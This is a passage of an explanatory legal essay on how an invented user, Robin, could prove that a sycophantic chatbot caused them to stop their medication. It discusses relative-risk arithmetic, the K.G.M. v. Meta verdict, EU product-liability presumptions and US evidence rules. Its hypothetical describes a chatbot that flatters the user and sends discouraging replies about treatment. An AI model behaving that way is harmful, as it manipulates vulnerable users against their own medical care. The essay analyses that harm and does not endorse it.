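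Jurors may give Robin's own explanation more weight than it deserves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Robin could also be wrong, either by blaming the bot for a decision Robin had already made or by insisting, "It was my own choice," after months of influence.

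Robin's explanations from before the lawsuit are better evidence than later ones, because Robin had no reason then to blame the company. But Robin's messages to the bot may only repeat what the bot had just suggested, so the best evidence is what Robin told other people before the lawsuit.

The wording test requires a search of everything Robin wrote, including messages from before the first chat. Matching wording is weak evidence if the expression is common. If Robin told a cousin "I know my body better than he does" two days after the bot wrote nearly the same thing, that would be good evidence that Robin had absorbed the message, but not that Robin acted on it.

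### From groups to individuals

Suppose researchers found a reliable relative risk for people like Robin. No such figure exists, so these numbers are invented. Of 1,000 comparable patients who used a careful bot, 200 stopped their medication within four months. Of 1,000 who used the sycophantic version, 320 did. The relative risk is 320 divided by 200, or 1.6.

If the sycophantic bot never kept anyone from stopping, 200 of the 320 would have stopped anyway, and the other 120, or 37.5 percent, stopped because of it. In general, the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is (RR – 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk.

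| Relative risk | Stopped with the careful bot | Stopped with the sycophantic bot | Extra cases | Share due to the sycophantic design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 200 | 320 | 120 | 37.5% |
| 2.0 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 200 | 500 | 300 | 60% |

The share passes 50 percent only when the risk more than doubles. If a court knows nothing else about a patient, it might treat that share as the probability that the exposure harmed this patient. A relative risk above 2 would then meet the "more likely than not" standard. The federal appeals court reasoned this way when the Bendectin case returned to it in 1995, and the Texas Supreme Court gave doubling a central role in another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997).

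Other courts treat evidence of a doubled risk as useful but not essential. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), an expert relied on studies with a relative risk of 1.55 to link asbestos to a man's colon cancer. New Jersey's supreme court held that the trial judge should have considered whether facts about the man could make up for a relative risk below 2.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raise a more basic objection in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988). The formula counts extra cases, but an exposure can also help cause harm in people who would have suffered it anyway. Suppose the bot led 100 of the 200 patients who would have stopped anyway to stop weeks earlier. It would then have affected 220 of the 320 patients who stopped, or 69 percent, although the relative risk over four months would still be 1.6. The researchers'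 totals would be the same whether the bot had led 100 of those patients to stop earlier or none.

Extra cases can also hide the people whom a product helped. Suppose the sycophantic bot, by being pleasant company, kept 60 patients on their medication who would otherwise have stopped, and led 180 others to give it up. The total who stopped is again 320, but the bot is responsible for 180 of them, or 56 percent. The studies of loneliness found that some users benefited and others did worse, so such a mixture is quite plausible for chatbots.

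So a relative risk below 2 doesn't prove that the bot probably had no effect on Robin. Nor does one above 2 prove that it probably did, because Robin may differ from the average patient. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 patients with side effects as bad as Robin's would stop with the careful bot. If the sycophantic version adds the same 120 cases, the share of cases it causes falls to 120 of 720, or 17 percent. If it multiplies the risk by 1.6, there are 960 cases, and the share it causes stays at 37.5 percent. Someone would have to study patients with bad side effects separately to find out which is right.

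Facts about Robin can then raise or lower the starting figure of 37.5 percent, which means odds of 3 to 5 that Robin would not have stopped without the bot. Suppose Robin repeated the bot's phrases to a cousin, and patients who stopped because of the bot were three times as likely to do this as patients who would have stopped anyway. The odds become 9 to 5, or about 64 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of three is a guess, so a court should exclude an expert who presents 64 percent to a jury as a measurement.

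Putting the replay results into the formula instead would not give the share of patients who stopped their medication because of the design. The original system's rate of discouraging replies was about 5.6 times the safer design's, so the formula would give 82 percent, which is the share of discouraging replies due to the design.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

No jury has yet heard these arguments in a chatbot case, but one has in a social media case. Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old from Chico, California, was a minor when she sued over Instagram and YouTube. She said she had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from 9, and that the apps' addictive features had caused or worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, which is obsessive distress about perceived flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

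Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles court sent the case to a jury in November 2025. *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that she found genuine disputes about causation for every defendant. The companies had also argued that Section 230 protected them because other people's posts were involved in the harm. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) ruled that the companies were not entitled to immunity merely because the harm would not have occurred but for those posts. An injury can have many but-for causes, so the posts' role did not rule out the platforms' features as a cause.

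Kaley testified that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. Her use peaked at 16 hours in a single day. She described the "rush" she got from notifications, which she checked in the school bathroom, and the limits she set for herself but couldn't keep (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial*). She said that she had not had the feelings associated with body dysmorphia before she began using social media and filters. Her lawyers unrolled a banner nearly 35 feet long with photos she had posted, almost all of them filtered.

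The defense could point to many other possible causes. Her father left when she was 3, she had had learning disorders since kindergarten, and classmates bullied her. On cross-examination she agreed that her mother had been physically and emotionally abusive around the time she was harming herself. Meta's lawyer also pointed her nearly 20 times to a deposition from the previous year that contradicted her testimony, often about how much her family had affected her mental health.

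Google disputed how heavily the plaintiff had used YouTube. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (2026) reports Google's evidence that she had averaged only half an hour a day on the site in recent years, but that average could not show how she had used it when she was 8.

The people who treated Kaley gave mixed evidence. Victoria Burke, her therapist for about six months in 2019, called social media a contributing factor, according to Malay Mail (2026), and said events on the apps could "make or break her mood." But Burke's notes from the time mentioned social media mostly as a place where Kaley felt she belonged.

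Alison Pratt, who treated Kaley for five years from 2020, attributed Kaley's problems to a combination of family, school, the pandemic, cyberbullying and social media. In a January 2021 session with Pratt, Kaley listed several sources of stress but did not mention social media, while in an April session she reported panic attacks and named social media and her family as contributing factors (Luciano-Adams, *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*, 2026). A psychiatrist who had treated her years earlier thought her problems came mainly from "significant" family conflict (Daily Journal, *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict*, 2026).

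None of Kaley's doctors had diagnosed her with a social media addiction. The only professional who did was Kara Bagot, one of the plaintiffs' general causation experts. Kaley said she had never raised the subject with her doctors because she expected them to tell her to give up the apps. That is a believable reason for the gap in her records, but it also means the records could not confirm her account.

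The companies' psychiatrist, Sonia Krishna, had interviewed Kaley for three hours and read more than 200 medical records. She testified that genetics and outside stress explained the illnesses, and that Kaley's mental health would have been the same without social media. In her opinion, Kaley used it heavily to cope with existing problems. *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, read out parts of the interview and accused Krishna of suggesting that explanation to Kaley through leading questions. Krishna replied that she had asked many open-ended questions.

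Meta told the public that the jury's only task was to "decide if those struggles would have existed without Instagram." Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial* that Lanier preferred the substantial factor test and explained it with a cupcake. A cupcake contains very little baking soda, but the baking soda is a substantial factor in making it rise. The example was clever because baking soda is also a but-for cause, since the cupcake would not rise without that small amount.

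On 25 March 2026, after almost eight weeks of trial and nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google negligent and found their negligence a substantial factor in Kaley's harm. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports votes of 10–2 on those questions and 9–3 on damages and how to divide them. Each decision needed nine of the twelve votes. Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta and 30 percent from Google. They also found malice and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google.

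The 70/30 split divides responsibility between the two companies. It doesn't mean Instagram caused 70 percent of Kaley's illness, and it can't show how much the jurors attributed to her family, since the two shares add up to 100. The verdict doesn't settle the scientific dispute between Bagot and Krishna, because jurors could have believed Kaley would have been ill anyway but less severely.

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and on 9 June she refused. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), from the firm that filed the suit, quotes her conclusion that the evidence was "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design was a substantial factor. She could have overturned the verdict only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. California judges may weigh the evidence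 themselves when considering a new trial, but they grant one only if the jury clearly should have reached a different verdict.

Kaley won even though several of the people who treated her put other causes first and none had diagnosed an addiction. So a chatbot plaintiff could still win if a therapist overlooked the chatbot, as Sewell Setzer's allegedly did. Robin's log would also help, because it would be a much fuller record than the notes of a few therapy sessions.

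However, Kaley claimed that years of use had worsened her mental health, and worsening mental health is easier to attribute to several causes at once than a single decision or death is. Kuhl also found substantial evidence that the apps' features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content," as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Robin can't set the content aside, because the complaint is about what the bot wrote.

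ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July. No appeals court appears to have ruled yet. MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026) reports that in August Kuhl let negligence claims against Meta proceed in another case, citing expert evidence that its platforms can and do cause the alleged harms.

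No second jury in the Los Angeles litigation has decided whether the apps harmed a particular person. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Jury selection for two more plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., began in late October. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. two days into jury selection. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant, was finalizing its own settlement by 2 November.

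## Legal rules that ease the burden of proof

Robin may still lack decisive evidence if the company deleted the log or refused to release its tests. It may also be impossible to know what Robin would have done with a more careful bot. Courts sometimes fill such gaps with a rebuttable presumption, which means they accept an unproven fact as true unless the other side disproves it.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

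The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and, like them, imposes strict liability. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so chatbots released earlier generally stay under the old ones. An update can bring an older chatbot under the new rules if it substantially changes the product and makes it more dangerous, but the company may argue that it had foreseen the change in its original risk assessment.

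Suppose Robin lives in Germany and uses a bot released in January 2027. The directive counts software as a product. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in the Council of the European Union's text, this includes software people use over the internet. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail in Robin's case.

However, the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The company could cite *Krone* (2021), in which an Austrian newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Robin's lawyers could answer that a newspaper doesn't compose its advice for each reader, and that the recitals make manufacturers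 liable for products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behavior. European courts may then have to decide, as in *Garcia*, whether the claim concerns the product's design or the ideas it expresses.

Compensation is available for physical injury and for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals require medical certification and an effect on the person's general health. Robin's hospitalization should qualify, but undiagnosed distress would not. Purely financial losses don't qualify either, so someone who made a ruinous investment because a chatbot talked them into it would have to sue under another law.

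A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and terms of service can't exclude liability. But the existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect by itself, so Robin's replay test, which compared the bot with a safer version, would need support from other evidence about the safety users are entitled to expect.

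In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, the researcher Julia Smakman applies these rules to another invented user, Alex, whose anxiety worsens over months of talking with a chatbot. She expects him to have trouble proving a defect even with the directive's help. Courts have had decades to work out what precautions an airplane manufacturer should take, but there is no settled standard for a safe chatbot.

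### Making the company disclose evidence

Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Robin's exported transcript and hospital records might be enough. The rule could make a large difference in Germany, where civil procedure has nothing as broad as American discovery.

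The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the company may have to compile evidence it already has into a new document. The company can also request evidence, such as Robin's medical records, if it shows that it needs them to defend itself.

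If the company doesn't disclose what Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the product was defective, and Robin doesn't have to prove bad faith. But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal," so a company that had already deleted the log could argue that it had nothing to disclose.

### What a court can presume

Article 10 keeps the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but makes several exceptions.

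Besides cases of nondisclosure, a court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques might be such a rule, but proving a breach could be harder than proving a defect directly. A court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, which is a much more obvious malfunction than fluent but harmful advice.

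Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect." Under the recitals, judges should decide this mainly by looking at similar cases. The presumption works well for faulty brakes and car crashes, but researchers have not yet shown that stopping medication is a typical result of sycophancy, and patients often stop for other reasons.

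Article 10(4) offers Robin more help. It applies if, even after disclosure, the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the disputed element is *likely* for the court to have to presume it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Robin would have to argue that the difficulties were excessive, but would not have to prove that they were or explain how the model works.

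How much this helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact to a degree that leaves no reasonable doubt, so claimants would gain a real advantage if they had to show only that it is likely. In Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already more likely than not, the same rule might change very little. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage.

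The company can rebut any of these presumptions, although Article 10 doesn't specify how strong its evidence must be. It might produce a randomized test in which the disputed design made no difference to users, or pharmacy records showing that Robin was already missing doses before opening an account. It can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. That would be difficult to prove for sycophancy, since researchers had published tests for it years before 2027.

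### Robin's claim in Germany

| Link of proof | Help from the directive | What Robin must still do |
|---|---|---|
| What the bot wrote | The court can order disclosure of the log | Make the claim plausible first |
| Whether the conduct was wrongful | The court can presume a defect, and Robin need not prove manipulation or carelessness | Show that a defect is likely, unless another presumption applies |
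| General causation | Similar cases can support a presumption | Show that the harm is typical of the defect, or that the causal link is likely |
| Specific causation | The court can presume that the defect caused Robin's harm | Show that it is a likely cause, and answer the company's rebuttal |
| Legal responsibility | A third party's conduct doesn't reduce the company's liability | Answer the argument that Robin was at fault, which can reduce or eliminate compensation |

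Specific causation would probably remain the hardest element to prove. The company could accept that its model is complex but argue that this complexity isn't what makes it hard to find out why Robin stopped taking the pills. The answer depends on Robin's side effects, illness and state of mind, which examining the model would not reveal. Robin's lawyers could reply that the recitals also list the link between a drug and an illness as an example of complexity, and that this link is often hard to prove because of the patient's body and history.

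Even if the judge agreed, Robin would need evidence that the bot's defect was a likely cause. The invented relative risk of 1.6 gave a starting probability of 37.5 percent, which might not be enough. Evidence of what Robin told relatives at the time could raise that probability enough.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU countries had to have in force by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria finished consulting on a draft in November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports no progress in many countries and meaningful differences between the drafts already published. These differences may cause disputes because,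 as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains, countries generally can't make their rules stricter or looser than the directive's.

If Robin's country were late in putting the directive into national law, Robin generally couldn't enforce it directly against a private company. National judges would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and Robin might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

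The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault had influenced an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to show that the output caused the harm, which is the hardest part of Robin's case to prove.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act is enforced mainly by regulators and gives injured people no right to compensation.

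### When evidence disappears in the United States

American courts have no single counterpart to Article 10. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), if a company loses electronic evidence, the judge first asks whether the company should have kept it because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, whether the company failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the evidence is available elsewhere. If Robin had exported the transcript, the visible words might not be lost, but the safety scores could be.

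If the loss harms Robin's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm, such as letting both sides present evidence about the deletion. The judge can instruct jurors to presume that the missing log was unfavorable to the company, or end the case in Robin's favor, but only after finding that the company intended to deprive Robin of the log. The committee that drafted the current rule, in force since 2015, reasoned that a careless loss doesn't suggest that the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, because carelessness can destroy evidence helpful to either side.

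In California, jurors may infer that evidence was unfavorable to a party that intentionally concealed or destroyed it. Judges can also sanction misuse of discovery, for example by treating a disputed fact as established. State law usually protects companies that lose data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), an appeals court held that this protection does not apply once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely. A company that automatically deletes old safety scores therefore takes a much greater risk if it keeps doing so after a user's family complains.

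These sanctions could help Robin prove what the bot wrote or what warnings the company received. But even if a court inferred that the missing log was damaging, that wouldn't establish that its contents changed Robin's mind.

### Inferring fault from the injury

In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court let the jury infer that the bottler had been negligent, although she couldn't identify what it had done wrong. This kind of inference, called *res ipsa loquitur*, generally requires an accident that rarely happens without negligence, a cause under the defendant's control, and no responsibility on the plaintiff's part. The doctrine fits Robin's case poorly, because patients often stop treatment without anyone's negligence and Robin took part in every conversation.

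California's product liability law is more helpful. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff proves that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The company would then have to justify making the bot more agreeable. But Robin would still have to prove causation, and the rule would apply only if the court treats the chatbot as a product.

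California courts have occasionally shifted the burden of proving causation too. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness.

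Robin could make a similar argument if the company had failed to install a safety system that would have recorded and responded to the danger. But in *Haft*, the defendants had clearly broken a safety law, and there was almost no evidence of how the victims died. A chatbot company might not have broken such a law, and a long transcript would leave less of the evidence missing.

### Whether Robin would have followed a warning

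Some states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning. Without this "heeding presumption," plaintiffs would have to speculate about how they would have responded to a warning they never saw, and jurors might dismiss their answers as self-serving. New Jersey's supreme court applied the presumption to a workplace asbestos case in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993).

The presumption would help Robin show that a warning against relying on the bot for medical advice would have mattered. The company could rebut it by showing that Robin had ignored similar warnings, perhaps including the bot's own suggestion to call a pharmacist.

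Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases probably can't rely on this presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a widow claimed that Pfizer should have given a stronger warning about suicide with its antidepressant Zoloft. A federal judge declined to apply the presumption under California law, and she lost because she had no evidence that a different warning would have changed her husband's treatment. A federal appeals court affirmed in 2004.

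### Suits without an injured plaintiff

The states suing OpenAI may not have to prove individual causation under their consumer protection statutes. Arizona's and Iowa's, for example, forbid deception in selling or advertising goods whether or not it misled or damaged anyone. A state still has to prove what the company claimed and why the claim was deceptive.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and whistleblowers whose warnings allegedly should have alerted it to the dangers. OpenAI could argue that some of its statements were general aspirations, which courts often treat differently from factual claims.

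The penalties can be large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set a penalty of $1,250 per violation and calculated the number of violations by counting deceptive communications rather than injured patients.

Such penalties normally go to the government, but Robin might still benefit if a state's lawsuit made the company's internal documents public, especially records of what it knew before Robin opened an account.

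### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, claimants would have four years to sue, and the law would apply to new lawsuits even if the harm happened before the law passed.

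Under the bill, Robin would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but would still have to prove causation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which criticizes the bill, quotes its requirement that a developer's lack of reasonable care be "a proximate cause" of the harm. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced. It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

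### Who should pay when the cause is uncertain

Supporters of presumptions argue that the ordinary burden of proof rewards companies for keeping evidence secret, or for never collecting it. The company designed the bot, chose what to record and can run experiments on millions of users. It can also spread the cost of injuries through insurance or higher prices, while Robin has to pay a hospital bill alone. In the October debate, the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared AI systems to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

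Causation is harder to prove in Robin's case than the comparison suggests. Investigators can usually tell whether a charger started a fire, but a patient who stops taking medication might have done so anyway. Critics of presumptions can therefore object that companies will pay for harms they didn't cause. They can also argue that chatbots will become less useful if companies respond by preventing them from discussing health at all.

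In the invented study of 1,000 patients, 320 stopped their medication after using the sycophantic bot, and on the simplest interpretation, 120 of them did so because of it. If courts presumed causation for all 320 and the company couldn't rebut any of the claims, it would have to pay all of them, including 200 people it had not harmed. If each patient instead had to prove causation from these figures alone, none could, and the company would pay nothing to the 120 it had harmed.

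A compromise would be to pay each patient 37.5 percent of their losses. If the losses were similar, the company would pay roughly the right total, but the 120 would receive too little and the other 200 would be paid for harm the bot didn't cause. California adopted a related solution in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women couldn't identify which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. But they all blamed DES for their injuries and were unsure only who had made it, whereas in Robin's case it is uncertain whether the product caused the harm at all.

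The case for presuming a defect is stronger than the case for presuming specific causation. The company has most of the evidence about how it designed and tested the bot, and can produce it to rebut a presumption. Much of the evidence about why Robin stopped the pills is in Robin's medical records, messages and relationships, which are easier for Robin to access than for the company. If that evidence doesn't show why Robin stopped, the cause remains uncertain, and a presumption only determines which side bears the loss.
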